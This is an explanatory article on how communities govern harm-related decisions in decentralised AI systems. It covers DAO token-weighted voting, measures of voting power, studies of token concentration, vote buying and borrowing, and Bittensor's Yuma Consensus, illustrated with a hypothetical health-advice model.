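# Collective decision-making about harm in decentralised AI systems

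## What a decentralised AI system is and what its community decides

A decentralised AI system is an AI model, a network of models or a group of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) whose designers intend many parties to share control of it. With most AI in wide use, one company trains the model, decides which requests it should refuse, and can quickly change that decision. In a decentralised system, a community makes at least some of these choices, usually by voting. Some of the choices concern harm, such as which uses are too dangerous to allow or how often a model may be wrong and still be fit for release.

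*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system as decentralised when no single entity or small cluster of entities can exert meaningful control over it. It also notes that many cryptocurrency projects are decentralised in name only. Since the label alone shows little about who controls a system, one has to check who holds votes, who casts them, what rule combines them into a decision, and whether that decision changes the AI's behaviour.

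### Blockchains, tokens and DAOs

A blockchain is a public record of which many computers keep identical copies. Allen and colleagues liken it to a bulletin board where people can add messages but not remove them. The computers follow a common procedure to agree on the order of the messages, so every reader sees the same record. To rewrite an entry, an operator would have to persuade or overpower many other operators. Bitcoin, which dates from 2008, uses a blockchain to record payments.

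Newer blockchains, of which Ethereum is the best known, also run programs, called smart contracts. A smart contract can hold money, count votes and pay out when a condition is met, and it keeps running even if its author no longer approves. This reliability requires every computer in the network to repeat every calculation. A large AI model needs far too much computation for that, so it runs on ordinary hardware elsewhere, and the blockchain holds only the money and decisions that concern the model.

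Smart contracts can also issue tokens, digital assets that people hold and trade. A governance token is one that carries voting rights. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a community that votes on proposals and uses smart contracts to carry out its rules. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) describes how a decision is usually made. Someone submits a proposal, for example to change a fee. Token holders vote for it, against it or not at all. Under the most common scheme, token-weighted voting, each token counts as one vote. If the proposal passes, the smart contracts put the change into effect.

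In practice, many DAOs vote on an ordinary web platform because voting on a blockchain requires a fee, and members then rely on somebody to honour the result. Many also have a security council, a small group of trusted people. Allen and colleagues note that the council can overturn a vote when it suspects fraud or capture. A community that wants protection from a dominant voter may therefore end up giving a few people a veto.

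Stake is the tokens that a participant locks up to gain influence or rewards. The participant may forfeit them for misconduct, a penalty called "slashing". Staking is meant to make cheating cost money. It works best when a program can recognise the cheating, as with a forged payment. It is less clear that it works when the offence is poor judgement about a medical question.

### A community with a health-advice model

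A community that runs a health-advice model might issue 1,000,000 governance tokens, each worth one vote. People ask the model how much of a painkiller a small child can take, whether two prescriptions are safe together, and how many tablets would be dangerous. The community has to decide whether the model should answer such questions freely, answer them with warnings, or refuse and send the user to a pharmacist.

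Each of these policies can hurt someone. Answering without restrictions may give a dangerous dose to a person in crisis, or a wrong dose to anybody. Refusing leaves a parent at three in the morning without the dose that was printed on a box they threw away. Warnings help only the people who read them. Members will disagree partly about facts, such as how often the model gets a dose wrong, and partly about how much each kind of harm should count. The example uses an invented community and round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple.

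### Three settings

Real projects and proposals differ a good deal in what they let a community decide.

Some networks pay many parties to produce AI. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this community-driven training, in which separate parties pool their computers over the internet, from training that one large company spreads over several of its own data centres while keeping central control. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) that such peers trained together. They could join and leave as they pleased, and a scoring mechanism rewarded them for useful work. *Agora* (2026) goes further by giving each participant only one slice of the model, so that no party ever has the whole. Its 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters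 over 40 days.

These efforts are still small. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs used about 1,000 times less computation than the leading models of the time. Their scale had been growing about 20-fold a year, against 5-fold for leading models, but Epoch AI doubted that they would catch up this decade. A more basic limit on collective decisions about harm is that members of these networks mostly vote on other things, so helping to build a model does not by itself give them a say in what it refuses. According to Allen and colleagues, participants in Bittensor, a network with its own token, use token-weighted voting to govern its subdivisions and distribute rewards. At Modulus Labs and Giza, two other projects that are exploring DAOs, governance covers technical settings but not the models themselves.

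In a different setting, a community oversees AI agents that others may have built. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) describes a modest version that exists on the platform Virtuals, where users govern agents that have their own tokens, directing the agents' design and how they make a profit. More ambitious versions, in which a community would police agents across the whole economy, remain proposals.

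Companies sometimes ask the public about a model that they continue to control. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to a series of delicate prompts. OpenAI compared their rankings with those that a model produced by applying the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave, and found agreement about 80% of the time. Researchers, and in some trials an AI model, turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring others and setting others aside. The participants did not vote on the proposals, and OpenAI did not ask them whether it had understood them correctly. This is not a decentralised system by the definition above, but it is a useful comparison because OpenAI can change the model, which many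 communities cannot do.

### ETHOS, a proposal for overseeing agents

*Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues, 2024) sets out the fullest plan for community oversight, called ETHOS (Ethical Technology and Holistic Oversight System). A global registry on a blockchain is central to the plan. It would give every AI agent a digital identity, with its audit results, its performance record and certificates that its owner could not sell or transfer. Data feeds would report how the agent behaves in the world. Validators would put up a stake before checking those reports and lose it for false verification. Smart contracts would compare the results with agreed benchmarks and could then move the agent to a different risk tier, impose a penalty or freeze it.

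The tiers resemble those of the European Union's AI Act:

| Tier | Examples | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Warfare agents, mass surveillance, manipulative systems | Complete ban, severe penalties |
| High | Healthcare diagnostics, judicial AI, financial management | Strict oversight, audits, continuous monitoring |
| Moderate | Workplace tools, educational AI, customer service | Disclosure to users, privacy compliance, bias checks |
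| Minimal | Personal assistants, smart devices, recreational AI | Self-certification, basic compliance |

A DAO would govern all this. Developers, regulators, auditors, ethicists, civil society groups and users would vote on risk thresholds, ethical guidelines, and whether to approve a high-risk agent or withdraw its approval. Chaffer and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the votes of experts in their own field, such as medical professionals voting on healthcare AI, and of people with a good record of participation. This avoids simply selling votes to the rich, but whoever decides who is an expert gains power that wouldn't show up in a count of tokens.

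If the health-advice model resembles a diagnostic tool, it falls in the high-risk tier and needs the DAO's approval. Its developers would surely prefer to call it a personal assistant, because it could then certify itself. Chaffer and colleagues concede that many agents have mixed risk profiles or act in groups, and that four tiers may oversimplify them. They also admit that global agreement on ethical principles will be hard to reach, that parts of the design may prove incompatible in practice, and that nobody has tested it. They suggest a pilot in a single industry such as finance.

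Ethereum's *ERC-8004* is a related standard for registering AI agents, with separate registries for identity, reputation and validation. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) has since examined its use on three blockchains up to May 2026. Only 3%, 4% and 15% of the entries had a valid registration file and at least one working service behind it. Between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, showed signs of coordinated fakery. Removing the suspect reviews left 16% of rated agents on Ethereum with no valid feedback, and 78% and 87% on the other two blockchains. This failure of reputation is relevant to ETHOS, which would use reputation both to select the people who verify evidence and to weight votes. However, paid auditors with money at risk might do better than anonymous reviewers.

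### Which decisions suit a vote

A community should not vote on everything, even if its records are honest. Allen and colleagues divide the decisions made in building a model into those about data, modelling and evaluation, and ask how well each kind suits community control.

The choice of training data involves value judgements, since it affects a model's biases. But the initial text is so large that community members could hardly say anything meaningful about it. Their input is more useful during fine-tuning, the later and smaller rounds of training that shape how the model answers. In modelling, the number of layers in the network is a question for engineers, while the behaviour and values the model should have suit wide consultation. In evaluation, which tests to run, where to look for dangerous behaviour and what score to require before release are partly moral and partly technical questions.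 Allen and colleagues expect the technical side to limit how much control a community has in practice.

The choice between answering freely, warning and refusing is about behaviour, so it is one of the better candidates for a vote. But it depends on facts that a vote cannot establish. If the model gets one dose in 200 wrong, a majority that believes otherwise is mistaken. The members can legitimately decide whether that error rate is tolerable, given the downsides of refusing.

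Allen and colleagues conclude that people have explored community governance of alignment (fitting a model's behaviour to human values) but have not put it into practice. They attribute this to the difficulty of combining divergent values and to AI companies' weak incentives to give up control. A community would also need a way to apply its votes to the model, since a smart contract cannot retrain it.

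### For and against spreading control

Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan (2022) made an early case for decentralisation in *Is Decentralized AI Safer?* They worked at Algovera, a group that used blockchain voting to fund AI projects, so they had an interest in the conclusion. Their best example is Google, where some 4,000 employees petitioned in 2018 against the use of the company's technology in autonomous warfare, and management gave up a military contract. The employees had no vote, so management remained free to change its mind. Members of a DAO could have made the policy binding on executives, though the members themselves could still repeal it at the next vote. Clifton and colleagues add that a blockchain could preserve a public record of retraining, code changes and accidents, much as the aviation industry shares accident data, and that feedback from a wider range of people might produce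 models that suit more of them. Balietti and colleagues argue against central control on the grounds that closed decisions invite corruption and small groups fall into groupthink.

Central control still has advantages. Balietti and colleagues grant that quick decisions from the top often work better in a crisis. Suppose the health-advice model starts recommending ten times the right dose for infants. A company can withdraw it within the hour, but a community whose rules allow a week for every vote can't, unless it has already given emergency powers to a few people. Clifton and colleagues themselves point out that secrecy is another problem, because voters need information to decide and any of them may leak it. For example, a proposal to stop the model from revealing lethal doses might have to explain which questions currently get it to do so.

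A DAO that anyone can join does not necessarily have a diverse membership. Clifton and colleagues cite an informal survey of 422 DAO participants in which 79% were men between 20 and 40. They also warn that a coordinated group could buy enough governance tokens to take over a DAO, and that one person can appear to be many by operating multiple wallets, the anonymous accounts that hold tokens. Gaining extra influence by posing as many participants is called a Sybil attack. Where votes are allocated by token, splitting tokens between wallets adds no votes, since 1,000 tokens count the same in one wallet or in fifty, but it hides how few people hold them. In the DAOs that researchers have measured, a few people usually hold most of the tokens.

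The benefits therefore mostly depend on many people holding votes and using them. Wide participation does not solve the problems with speed and secrecy, and probably makes them worse.

### Two meanings of non-domination

Supporters of decentralisation often promise that no single participant will dominate. Hu and Rong (2026) show in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* why the lack of a dominant participant can be either a safeguard or a danger.

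As a safeguard, decentralisation means protection against capture. Hu and Rong take the idea from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who defines domination as the capacity to exercise arbitrary power over others. Someone with 600,000 of the 1,000,000 tokens dominates the health-advice community even if she has never voted against the other members, because they get their way only while she agrees. Hu and Rong say that a system's designers and the powerful operators of its computers could also hold this kind of power.

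A system that nobody dominates risks having nobody who can answer for it or change it. Hu and Rong distinguish two forms of this problem. In an accountability gap, a court or victim has no identifiable person to turn to. In an incapacitation gap, the person is known but cannot change what the system does. Their example of an incapacitation gap is Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that mixes cryptocurrency from many users to hide where it came from. In 2024 a court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison for money laundering, but the contracts kept processing transactions. Sanctions sharply reduced their use because other businesses complied, but the law could not switch the program off.

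Tornado Cash is not an AI system, and a system whose community can vote to change it is a less extreme case than a program no one can control. Hu and Rong acknowledge that a DAO leaves open the possibility of a collective human override, but its members have to agree on one. Suppose holders of 400,000 tokens want the health-advice model to answer freely, holders of 350,000 want warnings and holders of 250,000 want refusal, and the rules require more than half of all tokens to support a policy. If everyone votes only for their favourite, nothing passes and the model behaves as it did before. A single holder with 500,001 of the million tokens could decide the policy alone.

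If a child then takes a wrong dose, the parents can find only a list of anonymous wallets, and none of the owners chose the policy in force. Chaffer and colleagues would hold the developers and operators responsible first, and would require insurance for high-risk agents. The parents would then have someone to claim against, but the developers and operators would also have a strong reason to want final control over the model's answers.

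## Votes weighted by tokens and the power of large holders

Under token-weighted voting, a member's influence depends on how many tokens she holds, how many the other members hold, and who votes. Someone with 2% of the votes can therefore be as powerful as someone with 49%, and someone with 48% can have no power.

### From proposal to execution

Uniswap, an exchange for trading cryptocurrencies, runs on smart contracts and has a fairly typical voting procedure. It issued 1 billion of its governance token, UNI. Holders keep their tokens but must activate their votes by delegating them to themselves or to someone else. Members discuss an idea on a forum and take an informal poll, called a temperature check. To call a binding vote, someone then needs 2.5 million UNI, or 0.25% of the supply, as Liu, Ji and Lin (2026) report in *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts*.

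*Concave is the New Linear* (2026) explains that, after a delay, the blockchain then records a snapshot of everyone's tokens and delegations, and members vote with the weight they had at that moment. The proposal passes if more votes support it than oppose it and the supporting votes reach a quorum of 40 million UNI, or 4% of the supply. A smart contract called a timelock then holds the change for a fixed period, so that people who dislike it have time to withdraw their money. When the period ends, the timelock puts the change into effect without further permission.

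The steps differ at other DAOs, such as MakerDAO, which issues a digital currency backed by loans. A binding proposal there has no deadline and stays open until it gathers enough votes. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) reports that the votes an option receives are associated with its position on the ballot and with the proposer's own choice.

If the health-advice community copied Uniswap's thresholds, anyone with 2,500 of its 1,000,000 tokens could propose that the model freely answer questions about lethal doses. The proposal would pass with 40,000 votes in favour and fewer against. Enforcement would be weaker than at Uniswap, however, because no smart contract can change the model's answers.

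### Three measures of power

The Gini coefficient measures how unequal the holdings are. For n holders with holdings x₁ to xₙ and an average holding of x̄, the formula is

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

Suppose three members hold 49, 49 and 2 votes. The differences between each pair of members are 0, 47 and 47. The formula counts each difference twice, which gives 188, and divides by 2 × 9 × 33.3, or 600. The result is 0.31.

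The Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of participants who together hold enough votes to decide an outcome. If a proposal needs 51 of 100 votes, and no member holds that many but two members together do, the coefficient is 2.

The Banzhaf power index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures how often each voter is decisive. A voter is decisive in a group that has enough votes to pass a proposal but would fall short without hers. Her index is her share of all the cases, across every such group, in which any voter is decisive. If three voters hold 49, 49 and 2 votes, any two of them can pass a proposal together, and both are decisive in that pair. Nobody is decisive in the group of all three, because it can lose any one voter and still win. Each voter is therefore decisive in two of the six cases, so by this measure the voter with 2 votes has as much power as each of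 the others.

If the holdings shift slightly to 51, 48 and 1, the first member becomes a dictator, meaning she can pass or block any proposal alone. The other two have no power.

| Votes held (51 needed) | Gini | Nakamoto | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49, 49, 2 | 0.31 | 2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 51, 48, 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 65, 35 | 0.15 | 1 | 1, 0 |
| 30, 30, 30, 10 | 0.15 | 2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 |

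The Gini coefficient hardly changes between the first two rows and is the same in the last two, although only one row in each pair has a dictator. Ju, Valavi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?*, conclude that people should not use the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, to measure decentralisation. A community with a single member would score 0, which means perfect equality. The Nakamoto coefficient is better for votes because votes have a threshold, but Ju and colleagues point out that it contains no information about anyone outside the smallest winning group. Only the Banzhaf index shows that the member with 10 votes in the last row can never affect the result.

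The Banzhaf index has its own weakness, since it treats every combination of allies as equally likely, while two members who always vote together have the power of one larger member. All the figures in the table assume that a proposal needs 51 of all 100 votes. Many DAOs count only the votes cast, so a holder with far less than half can decide alone when the others don't vote.

### The European Central Bank's study

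In *Who to regulate?*, a European Central Bank working paper published in March 2026, Born, Gati and colleagues examined four DAOs on Ethereum. Aave and MakerDAO arrange loans, Uniswap is an exchange, and Ampleforth issues a currency whose supply adjusts to demand. They looked up the 100 largest holders of each DAO's governance token on a public website that displays blockchain records. They also collected data on up to 20 top voters in each DAO and searched forums, code repositories and social media for the people behind the addresses. Finally, they read 248 proposals and sorted them by subject.

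Risk was the most common subject, at 28% of the proposals. Members voted, for example, on how much someone could borrow against a given deposit. Like the health-advice community, they were choosing how much danger to accept.

Tens or hundreds of thousands of addresses held each token, but a few of them held most of the supply. These are the shares in May 2023:

| DAO | Addresses | Held by top 5 | Held by top 100 |
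|---|---|---|---|
| Aave | 160,973 | 48% | 83% |
| Ampleforth | 26,271 | 59% | 93% |
| MakerDAO | 94,766 | 38% | 84% |
| Uniswap | 369,611 | 46% | 85% |

Seven months earlier, the top 100 had held between 82% and 94%.

These shares are an imperfect measure of voting power because many of the largest holders were not ordinary voters. In October 2022, addresses belonging to Uniswap held 43% of its token, UNI, and exchanges held 22% of Aave's token. Born and colleagues could not tell whether the tokens held by a DAO belonged to its founders or to its common treasury, or how many of an exchange's tokens belonged to its customers.

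Most of the top voters were delegates, who vote with power that others have given them. At Ampleforth, the top 20 voters controlled 96% of the delegated votes, with the votes of only 5% of the tokens in circulation. The top 10 at MakerDAO controlled 66% with the votes of 10% of the tokens, and the top 18 at Uniswap controlled 52% with 14%. These small shares gave them great influence because so few of the other tokens were used to vote. The top voter at Uniswap was Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm. By May 2023, 125 holders had delegated their votes to it.

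Born and colleagues could not identify 25 of the 68 top voters in their first period or 23 of 50 in the second. The rest were mostly private individuals, cryptocurrency companies, student blockchain societies and investment firms. This is the accountability gap that Hu and Rong describe, seen in practice. Neither the members nor a regulator would know if one person, or a company that profits from risky decisions, controlled three of the unidentified addresses.

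The data were about three years old when the paper came out, but newer measurements are similar. Born and colleagues found that the ten largest UNI addresses held 53% of the supply in both periods they studied. Liu and colleagues found a share of 51.7% in June 2026. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) reports Gini coefficients above 0.99 for Aave, Uniswap and two other DAOs.

Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) studied 48 DAOs with large treasuries in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, using data from September 2025. Of these, 36 require holders to register their tokens before voting, as Uniswap does through delegation. In 32 of the 36, holders had registered less than half of the eligible tokens. DAOs introduced registration partly to keep treasury tokens and employees' unearned tokens out of votes, but it also excludes many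 legitimate holders who never complete the extra step. Five DAOs had nonetheless let unearned tokens be registered, and one had let its treasury tokens be registered.

All this evidence comes from communities that mostly manage money, and it applies to AI communities only as far as they distribute and trade tokens in the same way. However, the main causes of concentration do not depend on what a DAO does. Founders and investors receive large blocks of tokens at the start (40% of UNI went to Uniswap's team, investors and advisers), and anyone with money can buy more.

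### Why address counts mislead

Suppose that 100 wallets each hold 10,000 of the health-advice community's tokens, and that one person owns 51 of the wallets while 49 other people own one each. The person with 51 wallets can decide any majority vote alone. Counting people, the Gini coefficient is 0.49 and the Nakamoto coefficient is 1. Counting wallets, they are 0 and 51, the same as if 100 people held equal shares, because nothing on the blockchain shows that the 51 wallets have one owner.

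Counting by address can also overstate concentration, because an exchange may keep the tokens of thousands of customers at one address. Liu and colleagues measured how much the treatment of addresses matters, using the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market. The index is the sum of the squares of all holders' percentage shares, so a single owner would score 10,000. American authorities treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800 and as unconcentrated below 1,000.

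Liu and colleagues calculated an index of 872 for UNI when they counted every address with a balance. Merging addresses that clearly belonged to the same operator raised the index to 962. Excluding the tokens held by Uniswap itself and those at an address from which nobody can retrieve them lowered it to 109. Counting only addresses that had moved UNI in the previous 90 days raised it to 2,336. Each choice is defensible, but the results put the same token at both ends of the scale. The Gini coefficient changed by less than 0.003 throughout, because hundreds of thousands of tiny holdings keep it close to 1 however tokens are distributed among the largest holders.

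Liu and colleagues calculated a Nakamoto coefficient of two for Uniswap, meaning that two addresses held enough UNI to reach the quorum. They excluded addresses that cannot vote, including the timelock, which held enough UNI to reach the quorum alone. They infer that two addresses acting together could rewrite Uniswap's rules. This slightly overstates the holders' power, because two holders with just over 4% of the supply can make a vote valid but can win it only if the opposition musters fewer votes. However, the count includes tokens whose owners may never have activated their votes, so the number of people who matter in practice could be smaller than the balances suggest.

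Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Voting-Bloc Entropy* that even a perfect list of owners would not be enough, because separate people with the same interests can act as one large voter. Their measure therefore groups voters with similar interests into blocs and measures how evenly the tokens are spread between them. In its simplest version, the score is the negative base-2 logarithm of the largest bloc's share. The score is 0 if one bloc holds all the tokens, 1 if the largest bloc holds half, and 2 if it holds a quarter. Splitting tokens between wallets does not change the score, because wallets with the same owner fall into the same bloc.

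Nobody can observe interests directly, so Fábrega and colleagues estimate them from voting records, using a standard algorithm to sort members into three clusters for each run of ten proposals. On average, Uniswap scored 0.74 and Aave 0.54, which correspond to largest blocs with roughly 60% and 69% of the tokens. They also report a Nakamoto coefficient of 28 for Uniswap, whereas Liu and colleagues found a coefficient of 2. Nakamoto coefficients usually refer to a majority of all tokens, but Liu and colleagues used the 4% quorum. A DAO's Nakamoto coefficient therefore means little without the threshold and the list of excluded addresses.

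Fábrega and colleagues tested the measure by comparing Uniswap's informal polls with its binding votes. They expected more agreement in the binding votes, since the polls exist to build consensus, and the score did fall, from 0.78 in the polls to 0.66 in the binding votes. But this means that agreement alone can lower the score. If every member of the health-advice community voted to correct a tenfold dosing error, they would look like one bloc, though no member would have dominated the others. Fábrega and colleagues suggest giving less weight to proposals designed for broad acceptance, but somebody has to decide which proposals those are. Members who never vote can also form a bloc, which the researchers call the "inactivity whale" (a whale is a very large token holder). A low score may therefore reflect apathy, agreement or control, and finding out which requires looking at the votes.

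### Borrowed and bought votes

People and organisations can also gain votes without owning tokens for long, or at all. For example, Balietti and colleagues note that exchanges hold large amounts of governance tokens and could vote with them, although they have not done so in DAOs.

Steem, a blockchain for social media, used token-weighted votes to elect the operators of its main computers. In early 2020 the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought Steemit, a company that had held a large block of Steem's tokens since its launch. The operators feared that he would use the tokens to take control, so they froze them. In March several exchanges, including Binance and Huobi, helped Sun replace the operators by voting with tokens that their customers had deposited. The customers still had the financial stake in those tokens. Binance and Huobi later withdrew their votes, but many dissatisfied members moved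 to Hive, a copy of the blockchain that left out Steemit's tokens.

In April 2022, an attacker used borrowed money to take control of voting at Beanstalk, a project whose digital currency was supposed to stay worth one dollar. The money came from a flash loan, which the borrower must repay within the same blockchain transaction or the whole transaction is void. During that transaction, the attacker held more than two-thirds of the votes and passed a proposal that gave him the project's funds. He then repaid the loan and kept what was left. The project lost $182 million, according to a news report that Born and colleagues cite.

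Snapshots prevent people from voting with tokens from a flash loan, because the loan cannot last from the snapshot to the vote. But someone can still take out an ordinary loan of tokens for a day, wait for the snapshot, and return them. That person can then vote with the full weight of the tokens despite no longer having any financial interest in them.

Buying votes may be cheaper still. *SoK* (2024), a review of attacks on DAOs, describes smart contracts through which holders rent out their votes while keeping their tokens. Unlike someone borrowing the tokens, the buyer does not have to put up collateral. According to the review, selling votes cheaply can be rational for a small holder.

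Suppose that each health-advice token is worth $1 and that a harmful proposal would reduce its value by 10 cents. A member with 100 tokens would lose $10 if the proposal passed. But her 100 votes will almost certainly not change the result, so if a buyer offers one cent per vote, she gains $1 by accepting. The buyer can get a majority of 500,001 votes for about $5,000 and impose a loss of $100,000 on the community, which leaves the sellers worse off as a group even though each of them acted sensibly.

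Fábrega and colleagues show how bribery changes as tokens become more widely spread. A member who holds 450,000 of a community's 1 million tokens can win by buying another 50,001 votes from a few others. If 10,000 members hold 100 tokens each, a buyer needs more than 5,000 sellers. Bribery in a dispersed community therefore has to be systemic, meaning that it must reach many people. The researchers conclude that the risk of systemic bribery, though not necessarily of every kind of bribery, rises with decentralisation. In a concentrated community, the large holders can agree among themselves, so they have less need to bribe anyone.

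Bribery on this scale usually fails in public elections. The ballot is secret, so the buyer cannot check how the sellers voted, and thousands of sellers are hard to organise and easy to catch. Both obstacles are smaller in a DAO, where votes are normally public and a smart contract can pay each seller automatically. *DAO Decentralization* (2023), an earlier version of this work, presents a working prototype of a "Dark DAO", a program that buys votes while hiding who took part. Secret ballots would help against both bribery and the pressure to vote with influential members. Snapshot, a popular voting platform, hides votes until voting closes but then reveals them, so a buyer can still check them and pay. According to Fábrega and colleagues, nobody has yet worked out how to combine full secrecy with votes weighted by tokens.

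A community that spreads its tokens widely still needs protection against bribery, while a community with one dominant holder mostly does not.

### Whether large holders vote well because they bear the losses

The usual defence of token-weighted voting is that a bad decision lowers the value of the token. The largest holders lose the most money, so they have the strongest reason to vote carefully. On this view, giving them more say is both fair and prudent.

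MakerDAO is the best case for weighting votes by tokens. When its loans go bad, the system issues new governance tokens to cover the loss, which dilutes every holder's share. In March 2023 the failure of Silicon Valley Bank threatened USDC, a digital dollar, whose price fell to 87 cents. MakerDAO held about $3.1 billion of it. Born and colleagues recount that MakerDAO's members proposed, approved and put into effect emergency limits within 48 hours. Token holders can evidently act quickly and sensibly when their own money is in danger.

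*Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance*, a paper in *Management Science*, examines when the incentive fails. It models a DAO with one whale and many small users. The whale can push through a proposal that benefits only itself and makes the service worse for everyone. Doing so has two main costs. The whale's own tokens lose value, and if it has less than half the tokens, it must buy the difference. Large purchases drive up the price, so the total cost rises faster than the number of tokens bought.

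To show how these costs combine, suppose each health-advice token is worth $1 and a harmful proposal would cut that value by 20%. The extra cost of buying tokens is $10,000 for 100,000 tokens and rises with the square of the number bought. This simplified example leaves out the cost of selling the tokens afterwards, which the full model includes.

| Whale's tokens | Loss on own tokens | Extra cost of buying up to half | Private gain needed |
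|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $20,000 | $160,000 | $180,000 |
| 400,000 | $80,000 | $10,000 | $90,000 |
| 800,000 | $160,000 | $0 | $160,000 |

A private gain of $100,000 would tempt the whale with 400,000 tokens but neither of the others, because the small whale would have to buy too much and the large one would lose too much. In the model, too, harmful proposals are most likely when the whale has a medium-sized stake. Reducing a very large holder's share can therefore make harmful proposals more likely before it makes them less likely.

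The paper tests its predictions on 570 DAOs between 2020 and 2024, measuring growth by the value of the assets people deposit. When the concentration of votes rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), weekly growth was 3.9 percentage points lower. Growth was lowest where whales had intermediate stakes. This is decent evidence that large holders can hurt small ones, but it is indirect, because slow growth can have many causes and the data do not show which proposals were harmful.

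The model also supports requiring voters to lock up their tokens for a period, so that a whale cannot pass a harmful proposal and sell before the price falls. DAOs with such rules grew 5.6 to 7.2 percentage points faster per week. But Pahari and colleagues found that compulsory staking, like registration, helps to concentrate voting power, because people who are unwilling to lock up their tokens lose their vote.

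The defence has a further weakness, because the model assumes that the whale cannot bet on a fall in the token's price. In real markets people sometimes can, and somebody who has placed a large enough bet profits by voting for the worst available option.

For decisions about harm, the more serious problem is that everyone in the model holds tokens. Users need tokens to use the service, so a worse service lowers the tokens' value, and the whale bears part of that loss. But someone who asks a health-advice system about a painkiller for a child may own no tokens, and the child owns none.

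Suppose answering freely would attract more users and raise the token's price from $1.00 to $1.10, but would also cause two more serious poisonings a year. A member with 300,000 tokens would gain $30,000. The poisonings would cost her money only if they lowered the price, for instance through a lawsuit or a scandal. One well-documented death might lower it. A small rise in wrong doses across thousands of households probably would not, because no family could tell that the policy was to blame. Refusing to answer can also hurt people who hold no tokens, such as a parent who needs to know a dose at night, and those harms are even less likely to reach the news. Members therefore have a financial incentive to attend to whatever affects the token's price, which does not reliably favour either caution or openness.

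The community could try to imitate MakerDAO by issuing new tokens to compensate anyone the model injures. Large holders would then bear a real share of the harm. MakerDAO's programs can identify a bad loan from prices and balances, but someone has to judge whether the model caused an injury. If the token holders make that judgement, they have a financial reason to reject claims, and the largest holders have the strongest reason and the most votes.

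## Who controls Bittensor, a network for decentralised AI

Bittensor is a network that pays people to produce AI services and to judge one another's work. Influence over the payments depends on stake, much as influence in a DAO depends on tokens. But stake does not give anyone a vote on the network's rules. Employees of a foundation hold three keys, and any two are enough to change the software that everyone in the network relies on.

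### Miners, validators and subnets

Bittensor is made up of subnets, each a market for one kind of work, such as generating text, predicting how proteins fold or collecting data. According to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026), there were 128 active subnets in March 2026, with up to 256 participants in each. Miners do the work, and validators test and score them. Each subnet's owner decides what the task is and how validators should test it. In a subnet for health advice, for example, miners might run competing models while validators send them dosing questions and score the answers.

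The network continuously creates new tokens and divides them between the subnets. Each subnet also has its own token, called alpha. Since July 2026, a subnet's share has depended mainly on the average recent price of its alpha, as Arbos explained in the official announcement of the change, *The V431 Upgrade* (2026). So investors largely decide which kinds of AI the network pays for.

Each subnet's share used to go 41% to miners, 41% to validators and 18% to the owner. Bittensor's *Network upgrades, in order* lists an October 2026 release that lets owners change this split once a week. They can take up to 33% for themselves, as long as miners get at least 33% and validators no more than 50%.

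### How Yuma Consensus turns scores into payments

No program can check whether an answer is good as easily as a network that pays for data storage can check whether a file is still there, and a validator may secretly own one of the miners it scores. According to Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus*, the network therefore uses an algorithm of the same name to compare validators with one another and give more weight to those with more stake.

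Each validator divides a total score of 1 between the miners. For each miner j, the algorithm finds the highest score that has the backing of at least a fraction κ of the stake:

$$\overline{W}_j = \max\Big\{\, w : \sum_{i:\, W_{ij} \ge w} S_i \ge \kappa \Big\}$$

Here Sᵢ is validator i's share of the stake, Wᵢⱼ is the score it gave to miner j, and κ is normally 0.5. The algorithm cuts any higher score down to this limit. It then adds up each miner's resulting scores, weighted by stake, and pays miners in proportion to their totals.

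Suppose three validators score two miners, X and Y, and validator C secretly owns Y:

| Validator | Stake | Score for X | Score for Y | X after cuts | Y after cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| B | 35% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| C | 25% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Only C, with 25% of the stake, gave Y as much as 0.9. B and C together hold 60% and both gave Y at least 0.3, so the limit for Y is 0.3. The limit for X is 0.7, which cuts A's score too, although A only rated X more highly than B did. X's total is 0.55 and Y's is 0.26, so Y gets 32% of the miners' pay, compared with 41% without the cuts.

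C also loses income as a validator. Validators earn more when they back miners that end up well paid, but a subnet can exclude the excess part of a score when calculating those earnings. Under the strictest setting, C would eventually get 12% of the validators' pay despite holding 25% of the stake. The loss is gradual because the algorithm averages each round with earlier ones.

This protection fails when the colluding validators hold most of the stake. If A joins C and both give their whole score to Y, the limits become 1 for Y and 0 for X. The algorithm then treats B, the only honest validator, as the outlier and cuts its score for X to zero. Y gets all of the miners' pay, while A and C get 86% of the validators' pay with 65% of the stake. If they stake what they earn, their majority grows. Bittensor's guarantees rest on the stated assumption that most of the stake is honest.

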